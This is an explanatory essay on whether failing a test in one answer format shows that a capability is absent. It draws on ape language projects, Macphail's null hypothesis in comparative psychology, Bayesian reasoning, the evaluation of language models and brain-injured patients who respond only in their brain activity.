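# Whether failing a test in one answer format shows that a capability is absent

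## Capability, performance and the form of the answer

People who test animals or AI systems infer capabilities from answers, but every test accepts only some kinds of answer, such as a touch, a spoken word, a single letter from A to D, or a block of code that a program can read. The accepted kind is the test's response format. A subject that fails often does lack the capability, but it may also fail because it cannot produce an answer in that format or does not understand what the tester wants. A failure by a subject that has the capability is a false negative. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, argued about such cases for much of the twentieth century. Evaluators of AI systems now have the same argument, and it matters in practice because a developer who wrongly concludes that a model cannot do something dangerous may release it without safeguards.

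### Viki and Washoe

The best-known case concerns two chimpanzees. One was Viki, whom Keith and Catherine Hayes, of the Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology in Florida, took into their home a few days after her birth and spent six years trying to raise as a speaking member of the family. She hardly babbled as an infant. Voice training began when she was five months old, and according to Mississippi State University's *Viki Says "Mama"*, she needed another five months to make even crude sounds reliably on command. The Hayeses moved her mouth and lips by hand and rewarded anything close to the sound they wanted. The chapter on chimpanzees in *How Animals Communicate* lists her words as "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up", spoken in a hoarse voice, often inaudibly and often for the wrong object. A companion page, Mississippi State University's *Viki Says "Mama, Papa, and Cup"*, reports instead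 that she eventually used the words appropriately. She recognised far more words than she could say. *Language Instruction in the Laboratory*, a critical survey of the ape language projects, puts the number of spoken words she recognised at thirty-five to forty.

Apes produce almost no spoken words, and some researchers who counted only speech drew large conclusions from this. N. Kohts, who observed a young chimpanzee called Joni from 1913 to 1916, recorded at least twenty-five natural sounds but no attempt to copy the human voice. She compared him with her own son, who did learn to talk, and declared the chimpanzee "by no means human", though she had not tried to teach Joni to speak. The psychologist Robert Yerkes, however, suspected in 1925 that apes had enough to say and lacked only the ability to say it with sounds, and he suggested teaching them a simple sign language.

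Allen and Beatrix Gardner tried this in Nevada from June 1966, teaching signs from American Sign Language (ASL) to a young wild-born chimpanzee called Washoe. At first they only signed around her, and she made little progress. Then they began to show her an object, mould her hands into the matching sign, and reward her when she later made it on her own. They counted a sign as learned only after she had produced it spontaneously on fifteen consecutive days. *Language Instruction in the Laboratory* gives her total by that rule as 132 signs, rising to 160 by the end of the project. Because the Gardners accepted rather loose hand shapes, they also ran blind tests, in which the person who wrote down the sign could not see the object in front of the animal. The written sign matched the object about 60 per cent of the time. For two later chimpanzees, Tatu and Dar, the figures were about 70 and 52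 per cent. How impressive these results are depends on the number of possible answers in each trial, which the survey could not establish. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time with two possible answers, but only about 3 per cent of the time with thirty.

The difference between Viki's four spoken words and Washoe's 160 signs can't be attributed to the answer format alone. The two chimpanzees lived in different households, with different teachers and different rules for counting, and Washoe learned little until the Gardners changed their method of teaching. But her signs do show that a chimpanzee's vocabulary can exceed four words, so Viki's failure to say more was not evidence of that limit.

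### What the change of format left open

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had a chimpanzee, Nim, raised among signing teachers from the age of two weeks. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) accepted that signing avoids apes' difficulty with articulation, and that this difficulty alone might explain their earlier failures with speech. But they denied that signing apes make sentences.

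Terrace and colleagues' evidence at first seemed to point the other way. Nim learned 125 signs, and between his 18th and 35th months his teachers recorded 19,203 combinations of two or more signs, of 5,235 different types. The order was far from random, and he put a transitive verb before "me" or "Nim" 788 times and after them 158 times. To check whether he just had a habit of putting certain signs first and others second, the researchers multiplied how often each kind of sign appeared in each position and compared the products with the pairs he made. The correlation was 0.0036, so position habits did not explain the pattern.

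Other findings overturned the argument that Nim's signing followed a grammar. Children's utterances grow longer on average as they learn, but Nim's did not over nineteen months, although individual strings had up to sixteen signs. His longer combinations mostly repeated the short ones or added redundant signs, so that "play me" became "play me Nim". Videotapes also showed that a teacher's preceding signs had prompted most of what he signed, which a transcript of Nim's signs alone would not have shown. The records of Washoe's signing could not settle whether she used grammar, because the Gardners had, with two minor exceptions, not reported the order of her signs.

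*Language Instruction in the Laboratory* concludes that apes lack the human language faculty, but suggests that experimental technique accounts for some of their poor results, since a parrot called Alex did better than any of them. It also notes that Washoe's trainers did not know ASL well enough to use its classifiers, hand shapes that change with the kind of object under discussion, so she had little chance to learn them. Yet deaf children who see equally poor signing build a richer language than that of the people they learn from. The dispute therefore continued after the change of format, but its subject changed. Viki's critics and defenders had argued about words, while Nim's argued about grammar, and the size of an ape's sign vocabulary does not show whether it has grammar.

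It is also unclear what stopped Viki from talking. The usual answer is that a chimpanzee's vocal tract cannot form the sounds. *Monkey Vocal Tracts Are Speech-Ready* (Fitch and colleagues, 2016) disputes this, arguing that even a macaque's anatomy could produce intelligible speech and that monkeys lack the brain to control it. *Evolution of the human tongue and emergence of speech biomechanics* defends the older view that various speech sounds require a human tongue. A later analysis of recordings, *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech*, found that two chimpanzees, Johnny and Renata, combined voice with jaw and lip movements to say something like "mama". That need not contradict the claim about tongues, because "mama" is formed mostly with the lips. The location of the obstacle affects what Viki's failure shows about her capacity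 for language. A throat of the wrong shape plainly has nothing to do with that capacity. But if the trouble lies in the brain's control of the voice, a sceptic can reply that such control is part of what speaking a language takes, which would make her failure slightly stronger evidence that she lacked the capacity.

### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) gave linguists the standard terms for such cases, competence and performance. Competence is the underlying capacity, which for Chomsky was a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is what the speaker does on a given occasion, including any mistakes. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone urged researchers to draw the same distinction when they compare people with machines. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or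 know the material and still perform badly because of panic.

It is disputed whether a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a text continues, knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, therefore define performance and competence without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's "computational capacity to meet that normative standard under fair testing conditions". The preprint, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), had "ideal conditions" instead of "fair testing conditions". The change excludes cases in which conditions are ideal for a system only because the right answers happen to be words it often produces anyway, so that it succeeds by luck. Conditions are fair when the mechanisms behind the competence can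 work without interference from auxiliary factors, such as an extra demand imposed by the task or a limit on computation.

This makes it possible to investigate competence in a machine, but it does not provide a procedure for doing so. To know that the test conditions were fair, a tester must already know which factors are auxiliary, and a determined defender can always propose another. Someone who says that a failed test was unfair should explain what interfered and, ideally, provide a second test without it.

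Millière and Rathkopf also complain that researchers infer missing competence from language models' bad performance but don't infer competence from good performance. That seems overstated, because developers readily publish high benchmark scores as proof of ability. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) takes the more balanced position that neither passing nor failing a single test proves whether a capacity is present. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her.

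In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin draw on the philosophy of abilities to propose that, roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it were it to try. A lucky success is therefore not enough. If the model was not trying to do the task, its failure does not show that it lacks the capability, just as a person who stays in her chair has not shown that she cannot stand. It is hard to say what trying amounts to in a machine, and to tell from outside whether it happened.

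In testing, a capability is what a system can do under stated conditions. If the conditions are not stated, two people can accept every experimental result and still disagree about whether a system "can" do something.

### Four things that "cannot" may mean

When an evaluator reports that a model cannot do some task X, the narrowest reading is that the model did not do X with the wording, response format and number of attempts used in the test. A failed test directly supports that much. Similarly, Kohts could have correctly said that Joni did not speak in a home where nobody trained him to.

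A second reading is that no prompt, meaning any text given to the model, would get it to do X. This is a much bigger claim, because one success refutes it and no number of failures quite proves it. A failure called the reversal curse shows how easily the narrow reading can be mistaken for this one. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, a model that has learned in training that A is B often cannot supply that B is A. For example, it may name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Models reverse such facts without difficulty when the prompt contains them, so the failure concerns facts they must recall from training and does not show that they cannot reverse a relation.

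Theory can sometimes show that a capability is absent, which repeated testing cannot do. Millière and Rathkopf cite mathematical work showing that the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cannot solve many sequential reasoning problems in a single pass through the network. This result also depends on how the model is allowed to answer, since the same model can solve more problems when it may write out intermediate steps first.

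Third, the evaluator may mean that the model cannot do X even with tools. This claim is about the model together with its harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, explicit steps for reasoning and verification turned failed coordination between models into reasonable play. Van Duijn and colleagues use this example to argue that a capacity absent in the bare model may arise in the larger system. The model may therefore lack a capability that the system has. Which of the two matters depends on whether the question is about the model's internal workings or about what someone could soon do with it.

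The last reading is that the model could not do X even after modest fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. This claim is informative only if it specifies how many examples or hours of computing count as "modest", because enough training may teach the skill rather than elicit a capability the model already had. The ape projects were studies of learning from the start. The Gardners wanted to know whether a chimpanzee could acquire signs at all, and nobody supposed that Washoe could sign before they moulded her hands.

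These readings are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest, since either a calculator or more training may help a model when the other does not. Still, an evaluator who has tried only one prompt has evidence for the first reading and very little for the other three.

### How a language model answers

When testing a language model, unlike a chimpanzee, there are two places to look for the answer. The model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, splits "linguistics" into three tokens, "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). During training, the model repeatedly guesses the next token of a text, and after each guess the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the error. A base model has had only this training and has not yet learned to follow instructions.

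Given a text, the finished model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software picks one, often but not always the likeliest, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A written answer is the product of many such steps. The same numbers also give the probability of any particular answer, whether or not the model ever writes it. For a context c and an answer made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, one multiplies:

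P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Linguists test a model's grammar without asking it about grammar. They take two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and see which one the model assigns a higher probability.

A model's written answer can fail a test even when its token probabilities suggest that it has the capability. In an invented example, a test asks for the capital of Australia and accepts only a one-word answer. The model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Canberra" as the next token, 0.05 to "Sydney" and 0.50 to "The", as the start of a full sentence. Software that always picks the most likely token will begin with "The", and a strict scorer will mark the answer wrong, although the model gives "Canberra" six times the probability of "Sydney". Base models often produce such results.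 van Duijn and colleagues remark that a base model that cannot answer in the format of a false-belief test may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions.

A model can also be less accurate when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text. The same textbook reports work by McCoy and colleagues, who had GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded in 51 per cent of cases when the solution was a likely English sentence and in 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Later reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy. The scores alone do not show whether GPT-4's failures on unlikely sentences are false negatives or whether its skill is fragile and likely sentences make it look stronger than it is.

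### From question to conclusion

A test has four steps, and an error can enter at each. First, the tester presents a question. For Washoe this was an object and the sign for "what's this?", and for a language model it is a prompt. The subject may misread the question, or the question may require some skill besides the one under study. Second, the subject must respond in a format the tester accepts, which is where Viki failed. Third, someone decides what the response was and whether it was right. The Gardners' observers had to read a loosely formed gesture as one sign or another. For a language model, the scorer is often a short program that searches the output for a letter or a number and finds nothing if the model has phrased its answer differently. Finally, the tester infers from the score what the subject can do. Kohts went wrong at this step, though her observations of Joni may have been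 accurate.

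## What a failed test says about a capability

Kohts heard no speech from Joni and concluded that he lacked something human. How well a failure supports such a conclusion depends on how often a subject that has the capability would fail the same test. Testers seldom know this figure, but Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much turns on it. Let C mean that the subject has the capability and F that it fails the test. Then

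P(C | F) = P(F | C) × P(C) / [P(F | C) × P(C) + P(F | not C) × P(not C)]

P(C) is the tester's probability, before the test, that the subject has the capability, and P(C | F) is what that probability should be after the subject fails. P(F | C) is the false negative rate, or how often capable subjects fail.

### One failure

Suppose a tester thinks a subject is equally likely to have a capability or lack it. Capable subjects fail the test 10 per cent of the time, and incapable ones fail 95 per cent of the time and pass otherwise by luck. Among a hundred subjects of each kind, the tester can expect 10 capable and 95 incapable subjects to fail, so a subject that fails has a chance of 10 in 105, or about 10 per cent, of having the capability. If a different answer format makes capable subjects fail 60 per cent of the time and nothing else changes, that chance becomes 60 in 155, or about 39 per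 cent, which is only a little below the tester's initial 50 per cent.

A bad format makes failures poor evidence but weakens passes only slightly, provided that incapable subjects rarely pass by luck or by some trick. In the first format, 90 of the 95 expected passes come from capable subjects, so a pass means a 95 per cent chance that the capability is there. In the second, 40 of 45 do, so the chance is still 89 per cent. This is why Washoe's signs were better evidence than Viki's failure to speak.

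The conclusion also depends on how likely the capability seemed before the test. A tester who was 90 per cent sure of it beforehand, perhaps because a close relative of the subject has it, should still give it about 49 per cent after a failure in the better format. Two people who agree on everything about a test can therefore disagree about whether the subject has the capability. But the failure should multiply both people's odds by the same number, P(F | C) / P(F | not C), which is about 0.11 in the better format and about 0.63 in the worse one.

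A failed test lowers the probability that a subject has a capability, at least slightly, whenever capable subjects pass more often than incapable ones. In those cases, the common scientific saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong if taken literally. But the drop in probability can be tiny. Not finding a piano in a small room is strong evidence that there isn't one, while not finding a fossil of an animal intermediate between two living species is only weak evidence that the animal never existed, because most animals leave no fossil.

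### Many failures

Repeating a weak test helps if capable subjects fail by chance, but hardly at all if the format stops some of them every time. Suppose, for simplicity, that incapable subjects always fail. Suppose also that the format makes half of the capable subjects fail every time, and that the other half fail 10 per cent of the time. Capable subjects then fail 55 per cent of the time overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). If the capability was as likely as not before the test, one failure lowers its probability to 35 per cent.

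A capable subject would fail five tests in that format with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, barely more than a half, so after five failures the chance that this subject has the capability is still about 33 per cent. If the tester instead uses five different formats, each with the same 55 per cent failure rate and each blocking subjects independently of the others, a capable subject would fail all five with probability 0.55⁵, or about 0.05, and the chance of the capability falls to about 5 per cent.

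| Failures in a row | Chance of the capability, one format | Chance of the capability, independent formats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 34% | 23% |
| 3 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 33% | 5% |

A thousand more attempts would not bring the middle column below one third. Repetition rules out bad luck, which was already an unlikely explanation after two or three attempts. An evaluator who asks a language model the same question a thousand times, but accepts only a kind of answer that the model never gives, has in effect run one test.

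Few formats are truly independent. Suppose one capable subject in ten does not want the reward and will fail in any format, while the rest fail half the time, independently from format to format. The failure rate in each format is again 55 per cent. But starting from even odds that a subject is capable, five failures in five formats now leave about an 11 per cent chance that it is, and adding formats can never bring that chance below 9 per cent unless the tester also changes the reward.

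### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, based a theory on the idea that failing a test is weak evidence that an ability is absent. In a 1982 book he surveyed learning experiments on vertebrates and found no convincing difference in intelligence, in kind or degree, between any two non-human species. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) he proposed treating this as a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers keep until evidence overturns it. He restated the case in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), published alongside his critics' replies.

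Macphail's argument begins with two species that face the same problem, which only one solves. The other may be less intelligent, but it may also see the stimuli poorly, have wings where the task calls for hands, or care less about the food. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman called such factors contextual variables in 1965. Nobody can make them equal across species, because it makes no sense to say that a goldfish is exactly as hungry as a rat. We already know that species differ in their senses, limbs and appetites, but whether they differ in intellect is in dispute. Experimenters therefore can't attribute the result to intellect until they have ruled out the other explanations. He added that the history of his field consisted largely of researchers finding abilities that earlier researchers had denied a species after it failed a test.

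Successes could not establish a difference between species either. A chimpanzee's success at a task shows nothing about pigeons until someone has tested them for the same ability, with training that suits them. Only failures could show that one species lacks what another has, and failures could always be explained in another way. The one difference Macphail accepted was that humans acquire language and other animals, as far as anyone had shown, do not.

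The experiment he discussed at greatest length concerned disappointment. Rats that have been running down an alley for 256 food pellets slow down abruptly when they find only 16. They end up slower than rats that have always run for 16, an effect called successive negative contrast. Lowes and Bitterman tried something similar with goldfish in 1967, cutting the reward from 40 worms to 4, and the fish did not slow down at all. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations and fish do not. He used "expectation" to mean a learned link between two stimuli, rather than between a stimulus and a response.

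That definition made Bitterman's claim testable, and his own later experiment disproved it. Goldfish first saw lines on coloured backgrounds, such as a horizontal line on red and a vertical line on green. Then they learned which line, now on black, brought food. Finally they had to learn which plain colour brought food, and they learned faster if it was the colour that had earlier appeared with the rewarded line. So they had linked line and colour, the kind of association Bitterman had said fish could not form.

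Goldfish showed no negative contrast, but Macphail argued that the test conditions might be responsible, since even rats show the effect only under some conditions. Rats switched from a strong sugar solution to a weak one show no contrast in their running speed, but they do when the experimenter measures drinking or bar presses. Rat pups of 17 days, switched from a nipple that gives milk to a dry one, show contrast in how long they take to attach but not in how fast they run, so an experimenter who measured only running would have missed the effect in both cases.

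### Varying the conditions

Bitterman dealt with contextual variables by a method he called systematic variation. If the goldfish might have failed because it wasn't hungry enough, the experimenter tests it at several levels of hunger. If it fails at all of them, while the other species succeeds over a wide range, hunger is probably not the reason. The experimenter then does the same for other variables that might explain the failure. Each round makes another explanation less likely, so these failures are much stronger evidence that the capability is absent than repeated failures on an identical test. The method is slow, and Macphail observed that few researchers had used it. Most assumed that the variation would have made no difference.

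In his reply, Bitterman insisted that he and others had varied the tests for negative contrast in goldfish. Experimenters had fed the fish pellets, live worms and liquid foods, and had measured how quickly they set off, how fast they swam, when they entered the goal, how they struck a target and how they fed. None of the experiments he thought competent had produced the effect. Two reports claimed to find it in goldfish, but Bitterman called them deficient and Macphail doubted their methods. Toads and painted turtles also failed to show the effect, while monkeys, chimpanzees and two species of marsupial did show it. Bitterman thought this pattern fitted the animals' ancestry too well to be a series of accidents, and suggested that the mechanism evolved in a reptilian ancestor of birds and mammals.

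Bitterman seems to have the stronger argument on this point. If goldfish readily showed the effect, so many varied experiments would probably not have missed it, although every reward on his list was food, so the experiments might share one obstacle. But even if the effect is absent, that doesn't show that goldfish lack a capacity to learn. Bitterman himself granted that whatever they lack may not be a learning mechanism at all.

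### What counts as a fair change

Critics also complained that the null hypothesis led psychologists to accept successes too easily. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss, neuroanatomists at Yale, described how psychologists would alter a task until the failing species passed, then declare the two species equal. But the changes might have let the animal pass without the ability in question. In the first example above, incapable subjects passed 5 per cent of the time. If an easier version lets 40 per cent of them pass, while capable subjects still pass 90 per cent of the time, the chance that a subject who passes has the capability falls from 95 per cent to 69 per cent.

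Experiments with pigeons in a radial maze, which has several arms with food at the ends, show how hard it is to judge such changes. In 1981 Bond and colleagues found that pigeons were worse than rats at remembering which arms they had already emptied. Roberts and Van Veldhuizen then changed the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the earlier rats. Macphail called these changes relatively minor. Timothy Johnston, of the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, replied that they included coloured cards as landmarks and up to 200 trials of graduated training, neither of which rats need. He preferred an experiment by Spetch and Edwards, whose pigeons flew between scattered perches and matched the rats without special training. Johnston argued that it makes sense to ask whether pigeons have spatial memory only if the environment is specified. If so, both sides may be right,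 since pigeons can remember where they have fed but need more help than rats to do it in a maze.

In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Roger Thomas proposed getting around contextual variables by arranging learning tasks in a hierarchy of eight levels, from habituation to complex concepts, and using the same kinds of stimuli, responses and rewards at every level. An animal that passes one level and fails the next evidently sees the stimuli, can make the response and wants the reward, so its failure must come from the intellectual demands of the harder task.

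Thomas had tried this with rats on the oddity problem, in which the animal must choose the one object that differs from the others. The rats received 300 problems of five trials each. On the second trial of a new problem they did better than chance, which showed that they could tell the objects apart and quickly learn which one was rewarded. On the first trial, where only the general idea of oddness could help, they stayed at chance throughout. This result is far more informative than a bare score of "failed" because it shows what the rats did instead. Thomas had trouble publishing it. An editor and a reviewer mentioned the negative result, and he suspected that other researchers had similar unpublished failures. If so, failures turn out to be mistaken less often than the published record suggests, and the history that Macphail cited supports him less than it seems to.

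### The reassessments of 2020

Later work on pigeons exposes a gap in Thomas's reasoning. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, review matching experiments in which a bird sees a sample, such as a circle, and must then peck whichever of two other shapes is the same. Once the bird has learned to do this, the experimenter introduces new stimuli. A bird that has grasped the general rule should match these at once, but one that has memorised what to do for each arrangement of the old stimuli must start again. Chimpanzees and monkeys matched the new stimuli. In the early studies, pigeons mostly failed to, or succeeded in ways that had other explanations.

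Researchers then varied how often the pigeon had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all failed with new stimuli, and birds that pecked it ten or twenty times succeeded. Another team required twenty pecks, but to its surprise, its pigeons failed. It had trained them with two stimuli, which make only four possible arrangements, while the earlier experiment had used three, which make twelve. With three stimuli and twenty pecks, the second team's pigeons did about as well as monkeys. Like the monkeys, they failed when both new stimuli were unfamiliar shapes.

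The pigeons that failed had already mastered the training problems. They could see the stimuli, peck at them and want the reward, so by Thomas's argument their failure should have shown that they lacked the concept of sameness. On Colombo and Scarf's account they simply had an easier solution, memorising arrangements, and used it until the experimenters made it inconvenient. An animal can pass the easier task and fail the harder one because nothing in the procedure led it to use what it has. (Goldman-Rakic and Preuss might ask whether the extra pecks and stimuli taught the concept. The experiments don't exclude that.)

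Colombo and Scarf agree with Macphail that intelligence does not differ in kind between species, but they conclude that it does differ in degree. Monkeys needed two training stimuli and one response to the sample, while pigeons needed three stimuli and twenty responses. They think species differ in intelligence mainly in how much an experimenter has to adjust the conditions. They also argue that some contextual variables should be taken more seriously than others. An apparatus that keeps an animal from taking in the stimulus is a serious excuse, but few people would blame a failure on a small difference in the size of the pictures. In Bayesian terms, an excuse should raise P(F | C) only as far as there is reason to believe that it applies.

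Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that real differences between species have now emerged. If contextual variables caused the differences in scores, they say, distant relatives should differ more than close ones, because it is harder to design one task that suits the senses and habits of both. They point to tests in which a reward moves out of sight inside a container and the animal must work out where it ended up. Great apes, parrots, and crows and their relatives pass. Four species of lemur, which are much more closely related to apes than birds are, can follow the reward only while it is visible. Ring doves can find a hidden reward but lose track of it once its container moves.

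This is good evidence against the idea that poor test conditions explain everything, though kinship is only a rough guide to which traits animals share. Apes, crows and parrots all handle objects a lot, so an interest in investigating containers could have evolved separately in each, just as Bastos and Taylor suppose the reasoning did. Another of their examples avoids this problem. Species in the crow family that hide food do better on a spatial task than species that don't, but the two groups do about equally well on a colour task. If the species that don't hide food were generally less interested or made less effort, they would have scored lower on both tasks.

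Bastos and Taylor nevertheless accept Macphail's premise that it is often impossible to tell why an animal failed. Apes did much better at getting food out of a tube past a trap when they could use a tool to pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away. Adapting a task to each species makes comparison harder, but species given the same task may understand it differently.

Hahn and Rose (2020), in *Working Memory as an Indicator for Comparative Cognition*, suggest recording neural activity during memory tasks and comparing species by how much information it holds. In one such task, an animal sees a colour, waits a few seconds after it disappears, and then has to choose the same colour again. In both mammals and birds, certain neurons stay active through the wait in a pattern that depends on the colour, and this pattern fades or is wrong when the animal goes on to choose wrongly.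 Recording it can therefore help to separate a lapse of memory from a fault in the response. But the animal still has to perform the task during the recording, and a fish that is soon full or a snake that eats once a month may not do so. The experimenter also has to choose stimuli the animal can tell apart, because a pigeon that can't distinguish two smells can't remember which one it smelled.

### The charge that nothing could refute the claim

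If a defender can always blame a failure on the test conditions, it seems that no evidence could count against the capability. Edmund Fantino, a psychologist largely sympathetic to Macphail, made this complaint about the null hypothesis, which he called "almost inviolate in principle". James Kalat, of North Carolina State University, made the same complaint by imagining psychologists from another planet who compare Earth's calculating devices and find that computers can solve problems that an abacus can't. One of the psychologists objects that the abacus might do everything the computers do if someone tested it under the right conditions.

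Kalat also noticed that the choice of null hypothesis determines which side must supply evidence. One can assume that all species are equal until someone shows otherwise, or that frogs cannot do a complex task until a frog does it. Macphail used the first assumption for intelligence and the second for language. Andreas Elepfandt, a biologist at Konstanz, added that if the tests were too poor to reveal differences, they were also too poor to show equality. He also noted that researchers had rigorously tested fewer than 1 per cent of vertebrate species. Macphail conceded that there was far too little evidence to adopt the null hypothesis for intelligence with confidence. His argument is more useful as a warning about interpreting failed tests than as a case for equal intelligence.

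The charge is fair when the defender won't say what went wrong. Someone who holds that a capable subject would have failed every test so far, for unknown reasons, sets P(F | C), the probability of failure given the capability, at or near 1. The failures then do little or nothing to lower the probability of the capability, because the claim no longer predicts anything about what the subject will do. Bitterman had reason to object when Macphail attributed the absence of a contrast effect in goldfish to some inappropriate condition without saying which.

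The situation is different when the defender names the obstacle. Suppose a subject that failed in the poor format still has a 39 per cent chance of having the capability. The defender blames the format, proposes another without that problem, and agrees in advance that capable subjects would fail it only 10 per cent of the time. Incapable subjects would still fail 95 per cent of the time. If the subject passes, the chance rises to about 92 per cent. If it fails again, the chance drops to about 6 per cent. After a second failure the defender may name another obstacle, but must then claim that two separate things went wrong. By the fifth failure in independent formats, the defender must claim that five separate problems happened to coincide. The pigeon experiments tested a named obstacle, the number of pecks, and the defence turned out to be right.

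The claim must also limit the help that the subject may receive. An experimenter could refute "pigeons can learn a radial maze in 50 trials without coloured cards" in a few weeks, but could never refute the same claim without those limits. People who say a capability is absent must be equally precise, because they can dismiss every success as a trick, just as their opponents can dismiss every failure. Bitterman's claim about fish was precise enough. He defined what he meant by an expectation, and he gave up the claim when his goldfish formed one.

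## Answers the system cannot physically or technically produce

A physical obstacle is often the easiest kind to test, because the tester can remove it and leave the rest of the problem unchanged. The Gardners did roughly this when they replaced speech with signs. Gibbons had a similar problem with their hands. Their long, hooked fingers and short thumbs are useful for moving through branches but make it hard to pick up something thin that lies flat. Gibbons did badly in early tests where strings lay on a flat surface and the animal had to pull in the one tied to food. In 1967 Benjamin Beck raised the strings so that gibbons could get their fingers around them, and the animals did better. They still had to see that pulling a string would bring the food, so the earlier failures probably had more to do with grip than with understanding. Several researchers think that fine motor skill also affects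 whether other species can solve string problems at all, according to *Patterned-String Tasks*, a study of parrots.

### An elephant with a stick

Elephants had also done poorly on tests of sudden problem solving, such as using a stick to get food that is out of reach. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) gave three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington bamboo sticks and put fruit beyond the bars of their enclosure. None of them reached for the fruit with a stick. Yet they used the sticks to scratch themselves, hit the walls and pry at the doors, so they were able to hold and handle them.

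The researchers then moved outdoors and hung fruit from a cable overhead. They supplied sticks again, along with a heavy object that an elephant could push under the fruit and stand on. The two females, aged 33 and 61, had an aluminium tub and used neither the tub nor the sticks in 28 sessions. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, had a plastic cube. For six sessions he didn't use it to get food. In the seventh he rolled it under the branch holding the fruit, put his front feet on it and pulled the branch down, with no earlier failed attempts at doing this. The next day he used the cube nine times, once to reach blossoms on a tree at the edge of the yard. Later he fetched it from behind a wall, and when the researchers took it away he used a tractor tyre.

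Foerder and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the trunk works. An elephant finds food by smell and touch with the tip of its trunk, but when it grips a stick, the tip curls backwards and may close. The elephant would then be like a person reaching for something with their eyes shut. Consistent with this, an extensive review of elephant tool use contained only one case of an elephant getting food with a tool held in its trunk.

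The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. A direct test would need a tool that leaves the tip of the trunk free but is otherwise like the stick, and the cube differs from a stick in many ways. Kandula also had the cube for six sessions before he used it, so removing the obstacle was not enough by itself. Of the two elephants he might have learned from, the older had no history of such behavior, but his mother, Shanthi, had moved objects and stood on them to reach things several times as an adolescent. She never did so in the test, which makes her a clear case of a subject that could once do what the test required and still failed. The trunk explanation doesn't account for her failure, because the tub she was given left her trunk free.

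An answer can be physically possible but still hard to produce, as may have been the case for some crows. Teschke, Wascher and colleagues (2013), in *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?*, offered birds two hooked canes, only one of which had food inside its hook, so that pulling it would bring the food along. Five of eight New Caledonian crows, which use tools in the wild, learned to choose the right cane. None of the seven carrion and hooded crows did, and those species do not normally use tools. The birds that failed touched the canes as quickly as the others, after about nine seconds, and learned an ordinary colour discrimination at the same speed. So they could reach the apparatus and wanted the food, but handling an unfamiliar tool may have taken up attention they needed for choosing. Teschke and colleagues declined to conclude that these crows lacked the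 ability, and recommended simpler versions of the task that test the same ability.

### Patients who do not move

Some people with severe brain injuries wake and open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, which doctors call a vegetative state. In the usual examination, doctors ask the patient to move or speak. A patient who understands the requests but can't carry them out will fail every item.

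In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after her injury. They told her to imagine playing tennis whenever she heard "tennis" and moving around her house whenever she heard "house". Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, showed activity in an area involved in movement during the first task and in areas involved in navigation during the second. Her responses were indistinguishable from those of healthy people, according to *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness*. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a review, describes later work that found the same thing with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. Doctors now use the term cognitive motor dissociation for patients who respond to commands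 in their brain activity but not in their movements.

A follow-up tested 54 patients, and five responded, including four diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. According to another review, *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, one of the five could also use the imagery to answer simple questions. Those answers are much better evidence of understanding than the brain activity alone. The word "tennis" might set off a response in a damaged brain without any understanding, but it is hard to see how that would produce answers to questions.

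The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), pooled 353 patients from six centres. Of the 241 who followed no commands at the bedside, 60, or 25 per cent, followed them on fMRI, EEG or both. *Can she hear me?*, an article on suffering in such patients, slightly misstates this result by applying "up to 1 in 4" to those with a vegetative diagnosis. The 241 also included patients who showed some awareness, for instance by following an object with their eyes, and they made up 53 per cent of those who responded. The published percentages imply that about 28 of 140 patients in coma or a vegetative state responded, or one in five. The rate also ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which recruited different patients and used different tasks.

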